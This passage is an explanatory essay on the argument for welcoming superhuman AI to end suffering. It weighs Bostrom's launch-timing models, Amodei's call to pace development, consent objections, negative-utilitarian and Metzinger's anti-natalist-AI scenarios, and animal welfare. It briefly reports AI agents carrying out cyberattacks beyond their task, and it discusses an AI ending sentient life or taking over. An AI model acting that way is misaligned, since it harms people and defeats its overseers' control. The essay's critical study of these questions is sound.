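# Ending suffering as a reason to welcome superhuman AI, and the objections to a permanent state of zero suffering

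## What is the argument for welcoming superhuman AI in order to end suffering?

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that would far exceed humans in nearly all intellectual work, including science and medicine. Some people argue that humanity should welcome it, even at great risk, because of the suffering and death it might prevent. Disease and old age kill people every day, and humans and animals suffer on an enormous scale. A machine that could do a century of research in a decade might end much of this, perhaps all of it. Much of the public argument about superhuman AI instead concerns its danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for instance, call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

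The moral ideas behind this argument are older than AI, and the people who hold them do not all want the same future.

### The premises

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. Death and suffering are very great evils.
2. Superhuman AI could end them.
3. Nothing else will end them soon.
4. Large risks are worth accepting in order to end evils of that size.
5. Therefore humanity should welcome superhuman AI, even if building it is very dangerous.

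The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the best-known recent defence of something close to this. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A roulette player who puts down the gun walks away healthy. Humanity, Bostrom thinks, is more like a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide about bypass surgery: the operation may kill him on the table, but without it he faces a small risk every day, and the days add up. By Bostrom's figure 170,000 people die every day, and a world that forgoes superintelligence keeps that toll, along with "widespread suffering among humans and animals" and whatever dangers other technologies bring. At that rate about 62 million people die in a year and some 620 million in a decade. (That is the price of a ten-year delay only if the AI would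 have prevented every one of those deaths, which is a lot to assume.)

The argument starts from the premise that death and suffering are great evils, which few people would dispute. But preventing one can mean allowing the other. A surgeon who saves a patient with incurable pain prevents a death but prolongs some suffering, whereas killing the patient painlessly would end the suffering by causing a death. If superhuman AI is going to cure both, nobody has to choose between them.

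The claim that superhuman AI could cure both is a forecast. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a detailed case for the medical half in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries come late. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a method of editing genes. Amodei infers that the main thing biology lacks is talent. If AI systems could design and direct experiments as a senior scientist does, he thinks discoveries might come at least ten times as fast, and medicine might make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.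 He is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and have to be done in sequence.

This is an informed guess by someone whose company sells AI, and Amodei himself says he used no rigorous method to draw up his list of expected advances. The forecast also falls short of what the argument requires, because a person cured of every disease can still be grieving, lonely or bored. Amodei does extend it to depression, addiction and the milder distress of everyday life, but his five fields, which range from physical health to work and meaning, all concern humans and leave out animal welfare. The power that could relieve suffering could also produce it. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe how a superintelligence indifferent to pain might create suffering "vastly exceeding"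 everything in Earth's history so far, which they call a suffering risk, or s-risk.

The claim that nothing other than superhuman AI will end suffering soon is easier to defend for some evils than for others. For the capacity to suffer itself, the work of David Pearce supports it. Pearce is a British philosopher who has argued for thirty years that biotechnology should abolish suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) expected this to take "the next thousand years or so". He has since become less sure of the timescale. In an interview with Raal (2025) in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he said that one could already sketch a hundred-year plan using extensions of existing technology, but he doubted that any society would carry it out. He also said that nobody yet knows how to fix ageing.

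People could feed the hungry and treat farm animals less cruelly without any new scientific discovery. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that 795 million people go hungry while a third of the world's food is wasted, and that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Hunger and cruelty to farm animals persist mainly because of how people spend money and organise production. A superhuman AI would change that only if somebody directed it to, or if it took charge itself.

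The argument must also show that ending great evils justifies taking great risks. In Bostrom's model, which counts only people now alive, accepting even a high probability of catastrophe is often the better choice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but argues that developers must slow the improvement of their models. He reasons that even "an extra year or two", if developers used it to make AI systems safer, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison of AI to a throw of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

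If he is right, someone can accept all the claims about the evils and the cure and still refuse to take the risk today, because it may be smaller next year. Bostrom also allows for this. His heart patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, as long as the patient doesn't die first. So even if the argument works, it supports building superhuman AI at some point, and how soon depends on how fast the danger falls.

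### Rescue, relief for all, and an end by any route

People can accept the premises in three quite different spirits.

Supporters of the rescue version want people now alive, with their plans and attachments, to live much longer in good health. AI developers' stated hopes for medicine fit this version, as does Bostrom's paper, in which superintelligence brings cures for all diseases and therapies that restore the old and sick to "full youthful vigor". Ending suffering is not strictly the aim, since supporters would consider it a success if a man lived to 300 and still had occasional headaches and an unhappy love affair.

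A wider version of the argument extends relief to every being that can feel, including animals. Pearce is its main author, though his plan centres on biology rather than superhuman machines. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* he proposes to rewrite the genes behind pain and low mood until no creature has an unpleasant experience. Differences between good and better feelings would then guide creatures' behaviour, as pain and pleasure do now. He predicts that the world's last unpleasant experience will be an event with a precise date. He told Raal that the superintelligence he hopes for is humans who upgrade their own minds and bodies, and that he does not expect digital computers ever to become conscious. He treats AI as a tool, suggesting, for example, that AI-powered nanobots, together with genes engineered to spread through wild populations, could help people manage the well-being of thousands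 of species. Someone who welcomes superhuman AI on Pearce's grounds therefore adopts his goal but relies on a faster means of reaching it.

In the remaining version of the argument, any way of ending suffering will do, including the end of sentient life. Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* traces this line of thought to remarks in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* by Karl Popper, the philosopher of science and politics, who would have hated where it led. Popper saw no moral symmetry between suffering and happiness, because a person in misery makes a direct appeal for help, while a person who is doing well makes no similar appeal to be made happier. His political conclusions were modest. As the web page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes him, he wanted governments to fight avoidable misery and leave the increase of happiness mainly to private initiative, and he distrusted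 anyone who promised paradise on earth.

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, then asked what would follow if reducing suffering were the basic principle of ethics. Suppose that a ruler has a weapon that can kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would have suffered at least a little before a natural death, so using the weapon is bound to diminish suffering, and the ruler has a duty to use it. Such a "world-exploder" would be the saviour of mankind, Smart added, and of the animals too. He meant this as a refutation, since he took it that everyone would call the act wicked. (His brother, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in *Negative utilitarianism*, thought that charity should keep readers from pinning the principle on Popper at all.)

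The German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger later replaced the ruler with a machine. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), he imagines a superintelligence that is entirely benevolent and better at moral reasoning than any human. It studies the creatures of Earth, finds that almost none have even a neutral balance of good and bad experience, and concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings there. It reasons that humans cannot see this because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to keep existing. Metzinger presents the scenario as a tool for thinking and assigns it no probability. He notes that anti-natalists, who hold that it is wrong or bad to bring new sentient beings into existence, generally do not call for killing anyone. He also concedes that the machine's finding about Earth's creatures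 might be false, or that a friendly superintelligence might make it false by improving our brains.

So neither Smart nor Metzinger recommends the outcome he describes. Pearce comes closer to doing so. He told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, but also that in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life. He works to relieve everyone's suffering and, in theory, accepts ending it by any means. A person can hold both positions, and readers of this debate have to keep asking which one a given writer is defending.

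### Welfare, its zero point, and whose welfare counts

Welfare is how well or badly a life or experience goes for the being that has it. At the zero point, or neutral welfare, a life or experience is neither good nor bad for that being. Pearce puts present human experience on a rough scale from −10 to +10, with "hedonic zero" in the middle, and imagines descendants whose experience ranges from +70 to +100.

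Experiences and whole lives can fall on different sides of zero. Someone who has a terrible toothache one evening in a happy decade is below zero that evening but well above it for the decade. Pearce wants no experience below zero, so he would want even the toothache eliminated. Sotala and Gloor, in a deliberately simple calculus, score whole lives instead, giving +1 to a predominantly happy life, −1 to a predominantly unhappy one and 0 to never existing. A toothache in a predominantly happy life doesn't change its score. A person who never exists has no welfare, good, bad or neutral, so it takes an argument to show that never existing should get the same score as living a neutral life.

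The argument also depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, we judge outcomes by what they do for particular beings, which in the models discussed here means those alive now. On an impersonal view, good lives make the world better whoever has them, including beings who would otherwise never exist. The most familiar impersonal view is the total view, on which the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of welfare, counted as happiness minus suffering. Sotala and Gloor illustrate the difference with a choice between helping a million people who are in pain and bringing ten million new, happy people into existence. Someone with a person-affecting view would help the million, while someone with the total view would compare the total welfare of each outcome and may well choose to create the ten million.

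The rescue version of the argument fits naturally with a person-affecting view, and Bostrom explicitly adopts one. Such a view cannot by itself justify relief for all sentient beings, because if ending suffering takes centuries, as Pearce expects, nearly every creature spared has yet to be born.

A zero-suffering stable state is one in which nothing suffers and which lasts once the world has reached it, with or without inhabitants. This is much harder to bring about than a moment without suffering, which putting the whole planet under general anaesthetic would achieve. Pearce objects that if everyone who accepts anti-natalism stops having children, the people who go on having them will supply all of the next generation, along with whatever inherited traits make people want children, and suffering will continue. An inhabited world would need some lasting safeguard against the return of pain,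 and an empty one would have to stay empty.

Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence might become a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, and could then prevent almost any outcome that conflicted with its goals. This power would make a suffering-free world stable, but it could equally keep a bad or mediocre world in place.

### Four outcomes

Four simplified worlds make the disagreements easier to see. The figures for each world are the total happiness and total suffering of everyone in it over some fixed period, and the balance is happiness minus suffering, with both weighted equally.

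| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present world continued | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| A flourishing world without suffering | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A populated neutral world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the world's happiness or suffering. Metzinger's imagined machine would reject the assumption that happiness now exceeds suffering, and might put suffering at 140 instead of the table's 40. The flourishing world has the same 100 units of happiness as the present one so that the two differ only in suffering, although Pearce hopes for far more happiness. In the populated neutral world, beings have experiences, but none that are good or bad for them.

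Happiness and suffering have separate columns because a balance of zero doesn't show how much suffering there is. A world with 50 of each would also have a balance of zero, but it would be full of misery.

The rescue version and relief for all both support aiming for the flourishing world, at least for the beings each one covers. Someone who wants only to end suffering would be satisfied with any of the three worlds that have a zero in the suffering column. The populated neutral world and the empty world have the same figures in every column, so anyone who prefers one to the other must be considering something the figures leave out. People disagree about ending suffering with superhuman AI because they rank the four worlds differently and would accept different amounts of danger to move from the present one to another.

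## How much risk would saving people now alive justify?

Bostrom extends his comparison with heart surgery to everyone now alive. He calculates that, on his simplest assumptions, launching superintelligence would raise their average life expectancy even if it had a 96% chance of killing everybody.

That sounds absurd, and his critics disagree about whether the fault lies in the numbers or in the morality behind them.

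### Launching now or never

Suppose humanity has to launch superintelligence today or give it up forever. Bostrom assumes that without it the average person has another 40 years to live, roughly life expectancy at birth worldwide (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average and die mostly of accidents and other external causes. He considers 1,400 years a cautious estimate, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents.

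Call the chance that the launch kills everyone x. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as x is below about 97%. At a risk of 96% the average person could expect 56 more years instead of 40. He would also have 24 chances in 25 of dying today.

A more general condition allows the quality of life to change as well:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, with 1/m₀ equal to 40 years and 1/m₁ equal to 1,400. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch, and Bostrom requires both to be positive. If life afterwards is no better than now, the limit is 97% again. If it is twice as good, the limit rises only to 98.6%, because the extra centuries of life already put it close to 100%.

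The limit falls to 33% (1 − 40/60) if ageing proves incurable and superintelligence adds just 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. The limit also depends on who gets the treatment. If one survivor in a hundred had the full 1,400 years left and the rest still had 40, the average survivor would have 53.6 years left, and the limit would be about 25%. The 97% limit therefore depends on a cure for ageing that reaches nearly everyone.

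It also needs people to care as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year. Bostrom tries several discount rates in his later models, with 3% a year as the medium one. At 3%, 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and 40 years to about 18. In the choice between now and never, that alone would bring the limit down from 97% to 44%. (It is far from obvious that anyone ought to discount like this, since a year of life at the age of 500 will be as real to whoever lives it as this one.)

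### What a year of waiting costs

In practice people can wait, and waiting may make the launch safer. In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, while the risk of the launch falls as researchers learn to make AI safer.

If the launch risk is 20%, launching today gives people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years. If they wait a year, they get most of an extra year of ordinary life, but 2.5% of them die before the launch and lose their chance of a long life. Waiting gives them more years on average only if it cuts the risk below about 18%.

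People lose less by waiting a year for superhuman AI when the starting risk is higher. If the risk starts at 50%, lowering it to just under 49% is enough to justify the delay, because the people who die in the meantime lose only an even chance of a long life. If the risk starts at 5%, the delay must lower it to about 2.7%, a reduction of nearly half.

For a launch after t years, the expected number of further years is

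E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁.

The first part is the ordinary life people can expect before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The starting risk is p₀, and r is the rate at which it shrinks; a cut of 10% a year makes r about 0.105. E(t) is greatest when the risk has fallen to

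(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

and if the risk is already lower than that, people do best to launch at once. The following waits come from this formula, with no discounting and no change in the quality of life.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait from 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
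| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow progress in safety favour an early launch. If researchers can halve the risk every year, a few years are enough. If they can trim it by only 1% a year, people die faster than the launch gets safer, and from a starting risk of 50% there is no point in waiting at all. The long waits belong to the rates in between. This has the odd consequence that people should sometimes launch sooner because nobody knows how to make the thing safe. It follows all the same, as long as the only alternative is to die of old age. (If the risk is above 97% and never falls, the best course is never to launch.)

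Bostrom then adds complications, some of which favour waiting longer and others launching sooner. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19%. Discounting the future at 3% lowers that threshold to 15%, so people wait longer. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 25%. Even an infinitely good life afterwards would raise it only to 34%, because the better that life would be, the more people would lose if the launch failed.

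Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them on the spot. To account for this, he also uses a curve from health economics on which doubling a life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. This makes the waits somewhat longer.

Giving priority to the worse off shortens the delay that would be justified before launching superhuman AI. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick may not live to see a safer one. Bostrom rejects the objection that the old have already had a full life after seventy years or so. He thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. He cites a study by Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most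 one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

In Bostrom's most elaborate models, researchers make moderate progress in safety before they have a superintelligent system, very rapid progress in the first weeks or months after they have one to study, and less and less after that. The best plan is then often to reach the capability quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the finished system, the best plan is to launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. However, the tests he imagines are crude and can seldom distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

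These calculations assume that 2.5% of people die each year, which is too high for short delays. At that rate, some 200 million of the roughly eight billion people alive would die in a year, but the actual figure is 62 million, or about 0.8%. He chose the higher rate because a constant 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years, but real people mostly die late in those 40 years rather than evenly throughout them. At the actual death rate, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut a 20% risk of extinction to about 19.4%, rather than the 18% needed at the higher rate. Each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, which is more than the number of people who die during a year of delay.

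### An extra year or two

Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Despite this personal reason to worry about delay, he wants developers to slow down. One reason is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors. The other, the Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, was an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. His plan would put outside evaluators inside AI companies, have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

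Under Bostrom's model, the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for could easily be worthwhile. From a starting risk of 20%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below 18%, and a two-year delay if it lowers the risk below 16%. Amodei doesn't say how large a reduction he hopes for. If two years halved the risk to 10%, the average person's life expectancy would rise from 1,120 years to about 1,200, even after counting everyone who died during the delay.

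Bostrom and Amodei differ over when to slow down. Bostrom would save most of the pause for the end, when researchers can examine the system they are about to release. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn an almost endless amount from today's models about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, developers lose little by starting the slowdown now. But if safety research on today's models turns out not to apply to superintelligence, people will have died during a delay that would have been more useful later.

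Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks a year or two is nowhere near enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will take many years, so the United States and China must slow down together. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed, he would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

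Someone who counts only people now alive would have reason to wait for the risk to become very small only if safety research went fast. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, it takes about 28 years to reach 1%. In Bostrom's model, half the people now alive would be dead by then, and average life expectancy from today would be about 700 years, compared with 1,120 without the wait. Lifland's patience makes more sense for someone who also cares what happens to humanity after the present generation.

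Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. For instance, the work could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, or a short pause could become a permanent ban. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group may prefer to wait another few decades. He assigns no probabilities to these outcomes, and he says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

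### Future generations

A launch that kills everyone also prevents all future people from being born. Bostrom deliberately leaves these people out because his paper takes a person-affecting view. He still considers them important on other views, and notes that his 2003 paper showed how, from an impersonal point of view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. He has defended the new paper as a study of one moral view among several that a sensible person might give some weight.

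In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom can make reckless recommendations and then, when challenged, claim he was only exploring what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should answer for what he chooses to publish now and what he puts off until later. The criticism has some merit, since a phrase like "swift to harbor, slow to berth" reads as advice. But working out what follows from a moral view is ordinary philosophy, and the title of Bostrom's paper makes clear that it concerns existing people.

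A little concern for future generations would justify a much longer wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, someone who cares only about people now alive would wait just under nine years and launch at a risk of 32%, with a life expectancy of 774 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations could wait nearly 22 years, when the risk would be 16%.

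Many advocates of delay take the total view and hold that even a small cut in the risk of extinction outweighs any loss to people now alive, because the future could contain so many good lives. Some utilitarians who favour faster development reply that this doesn't follow when the danger comes from AI. Unlike an asteroid, machines that wiped out humanity might carry on civilisation themselves and live lives as good as ours or better, and on the total view a life doesn't count for more because it is human. So the usual case for delay, they argue, depends on an attachment to the human species, which is not a utilitarian reason. Without that attachment, they think the remaining consideration is the interests of people now alive, which favour speed unless the risk is high.

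These utilitarians concede that there could be a utilitarian case for delay if, for example, the machines would feel nothing or would create great suffering, but they complain that advocates of delay seldom make it. Serious doubt about such outcomes is enough to make the case. If there is an even chance that the machines would feel nothing, and their lives would otherwise be about as good as ours, their takeover would destroy half the expected value of the future, which is still an astronomical loss. Pearce, who thinks digital computers will never be conscious, would expect to lose all of it. It is fair to reply that conscious machines might live far better lives than we do, which could favor going ahead. Nobody knows which is right, and since extinction is permanent and a delay need not be, a utilitarian has a reason to find out first.

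### Gambling with everyone or killing most

In a footnote, Bostrom adds that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity likely to die when superintelligence arrives. The simple model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a scheme that kills 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. In both cases the average is 42 years, slightly better than 40.

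Almost everyone would call that scheme monstrous. Yet the gamble looks worse than the scheme to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, and a failed gamble would leave nobody to do so.

Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows when life expectancy goes up and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, which is why he built more complicated ones. The risks those models allow are lower but can still be high. Waiting nearly nine years and then launching at a 32% risk is equivalent in the timing model to killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

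He has also suggested that going out to kill people may differ morally from allowing technology to proceed, and that the scheme would leave people with wildly unequal lives even if a lottery picked the victims. Both points have some force. But a developer who launches a machine that he thinks may kill everyone is doing more than allowing technology to proceed. And if the gamble fails, everyone dies, so the equality is not worth much.

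### Consent and what people want

Häggström thinks that whoever launches superintelligence needs humanity's consent, as a surgeon needs the patient's, and he is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. He asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population rather than unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

The surgery comparison is weakest here because it treats humanity as one patient, when people have different amounts of time left to live. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with eight years left does best if the AI is launched once the risk falls to 54%, while someone with seventy years left does best if the launch waits until it falls to 11%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict between old and young. He proposes settling it by weighing their interests, which doesn't involve asking them whether they accept the risk.

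A defender of early launch could answer that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. A dying woman who would gladly take the risk loses her only chance if everyone else prefers to wait. Her loss is a good reason not to give every cautious person a veto, but it doesn't entitle her to risk the lives of people who refuse. Häggström's condition is arguably too weak, because even a majority would be risking the lives of the minority.

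A majority might not agree. Häggström is sure that the average person, offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for a risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would think the question mad and refuse even a 1% risk. He has no survey to support this, but most societies put very little effort into extreme longevity, and many people find the idea repellent on religious or other grounds. People also want things that a sum of life-years leaves out, such as grandchildren or a world they can still understand.

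Bostrom discusses care for others. An old man might prefer a later launch for his granddaughter's sake, and she might prefer an earlier one for his, so Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. That works when both people are alive, but it doesn't cover their wish for humanity to continue after them, which people not yet born can't reciprocate. Bostrom has argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. This is true, but someone can care much less about the future than about the present and still be appalled at the thought of humanity having no future.

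Häggström rejects the argument that the gamble is justified because people may be confused about what is good for them and would choose it if they thought harder. He accepts that paternalism can sometimes be right, but not when it offers people very long lives along with a 95% chance of killing them all.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's patient needs the operation because no drug will save him. Bostrom accepts that people could wait much longer to launch superhuman AI if medicine found another way to treat ageing. If they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he writes, they might put off the launch for 50 years. Fewer people would die during that delay than in ten years at today's rates. Most people now alive could still expect to see the launch, and it would be far safer.

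He also runs his models with the death rate falling to one in 1,400 as soon as superintelligence becomes possible. The best pauses get longer, but not dramatically so at a discount rate of 3% a year, because people who discount at that rate want the better life soon. At 1.5%, some of the waits become long. With no discounting and no improvement in the quality of life, nobody would gain by launching while any risk remained, since superintelligence would bring no further benefit.

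Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is. He builds a detailed schedule for progress in AI safety but no comparable one for progress against ageing, although he says a breakthrough could push the best launch date back "considerably". He gives reasons for doubt, since clinical trials are slow and a treatment takes years to reach the whole world. But he allows that the breakthrough might come from AI short of superintelligence, or from a specialised system that nobody has to release widely. If such AI could bring even part of the medical progress that Amodei expects within ten years, the case for taking a great risk to get the rest would be weaker.

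### Years of life and amounts of suffering

A superhuman AI that killed everyone painlessly would end all human suffering, but in Bostrom's model this is the worst possible outcome. The model adds up years of life, each multiplied by its quality, so people who die lose the years they would have had. Chronic pain counts only because it makes someone's years less good, so curing it raises the total, while killing the person to end the pain lowers it.

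That result assumes that q₀, the quality of a year of life now, is positive. If the average year were worse than nothing, the limit on acceptable risk would rise above 100%, and even certain death for everyone would be better than continuing to live. Metzinger's imagined machine would reason this way, and some theories deny on other grounds that universal death is a loss. Bostrom's 97% doesn't support these views, because he assumes that people's lives are worth living.

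It also doesn't support a gamble on a world that is merely free of suffering, because a large risk looks reasonable only when the prospect is long and good lives. Suppose that a successful launch gave everyone 1,400 years of neutral experience, with no pain and no pleasure. Those years would have zero value, so it would not be worth taking any risk to exchange 40 ordinary years for them.

The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. Bostrom observes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and he takes this as a reason to tolerate an even higher chance of building one. But the survivors might not be glad they survived. If one in ten failed launches left everyone with 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years are good, the limit in the simple model would fall from 97% to 88%. If every failed launch did so, it would fall to 49%.

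The paper's introduction includes animals among those who suffer in a world without superintelligence, but its calculations cover only people.

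## Would superhuman AI reduce the suffering of animals and other minds, or add to it?

Humans are a tiny minority of the creatures that may be able to suffer. Anyone who welcomes superhuman AI to relieve the suffering of every being that feels must expect it to help animals, and must also consider the conscious machines it might create.

### How many animals there are, and how their lives go

People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That is about 1,300 animals for every human death. Fish are harder to count because fisheries report them by weight. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually from 1990 to 2019* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) uses these weights to estimate that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. *Estimating global numbers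 of fishes caught from the wild annually from 2000 to 2019* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) puts the wild catch at 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year.

Wild animals are far more numerous still. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) fish are alive at any time, making them by far the most common wild vertebrates. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that soil contains about 10¹⁹ insects, mites and similar creatures, more than a billion for each living person.

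How many of these creatures can suffer is much less certain. Sotala and Gloor cite a committee of the US National Research Council, which thought scientists should regard at least all vertebrates as capable of pain. The scientists and philosophers who signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in 2024 called consciousness in insects only a realistic possibility. Fischer (2023), in *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates*, tried to compare the gap between the best and worst experiences of various species. His middle estimate was about a third of the human range for a chicken and about 3% for a shrimp, but the interval for the shrimp ran from zero to more than the human range.

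With populations this large, small differences in these weights can change the overall conclusion. If the feelings of each mite or other creature in the soil counted for a millionth as much as a person's, these creatures would together count for as much as ten trillion people, but they would count for nothing if they feel nothing.

Many people who think about wild animals believe that most of them have bad lives. A female cod can lay several million eggs in a season, yet in a stable population only about two of her offspring will live to breed. Nearly all the others starve or are eaten, usually within days or weeks. If each of those deaths is painful, and the young fish have had hardly any time for pleasure, the pain seems bound to outweigh the pleasure.

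The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, tried to support this conclusion with a model. Suppose that animals feel enjoyment of intensity E when they succeed in surviving and breeding, and suffering of intensity S when they fail, and that the gap between the two is what motivates them. Feelings use up energy, and stronger feelings use up disproportionately more. If a share p of animals succeed, natural selection should favour the cheapest way of producing a given gap E + S, which in simplified form means the lowest value of

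p × c(E) + (1 − p) × c(S),

where c is the cost of a feeling of that intensity. Since most animals fail, it is cheaper for them to suffer mildly and for the few successful ones to enjoy themselves intensely. Ng concluded that the mild suffering of so many would still add up to more than the enjoyment of so few.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in Ng's original model. In the corrected model, either enjoyment or suffering could predominate, depending on how quickly the resources a feeling requires rise with its intensity. In a simplified version where one animal in a hundred succeeds, total enjoyment equals total suffering if those resources rise with the square of intensity. If they rise with the cube, there is ten times as much suffering as enjoyment. If they rise with the power of 1.5, there is 99 times as much enjoyment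 as suffering. Nobody has measured the exponent. Groff and Ng suggest that the balance may lean further towards suffering in species with more intense experiences, and that people who write about wild animals should be somewhat less pessimistic than they have been.

Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, dispute the argument from early death. They argue that counting deaths is misleading if many of the young die quickly or before they can feel anything. Animals that survive may also get a good deal of pleasure from ordinary activities such as feeding, exploring and playing. Browning and Veit don't claim to have shown that wild lives are good, and they think intuitions about this can go either way until scientists learn to measure welfare in the wild. Although Wild Animal Initiative is a charity that exists to help wild animals, it likewise says in *Transformative AI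 and wild animals* (2025) that nobody has any idea what the quality of life is like for the vast majority of wild species.

Someone who cares only about suffering can partly ignore this dispute. A deer that starves over several weeks adds to the total of suffering even if its life was good on balance.

### What would happen to farms

In March 2026, members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good, spent a week debating the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do roughly anything a human mind can. The debate took place in an online thread, Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026), and a live discussion, Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026).

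One participant, Erich Grunewald, conceded that technology has so far been good for humans and bad for animals, because it led to factory farms. But he thinks the alternatives to meat from animals have much more room to become cheaper and tastier than the meat itself does. He expects that many people will eventually be able to act on the concern they already feel for animals while giving up almost nothing. He compares this to the industrial revolution, which probably made many people worse off before it made them better off.

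The best-known alternative is cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising an animal. Lewis Bollard, who directs the farm-animal programme at the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, made the case for it in the funder's *What could AI mean for animals?* (about 2023). He argued that an animal's body limits how efficient a factory farm can become, whereas an AI that started from cells could combine them in ways evolution never tried. Sotala and Gloor discuss a related argument by Ben West, who thinks that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". In his view, they run factory farms because that is the easiest way to get meat, and would give them up if something else were easier.

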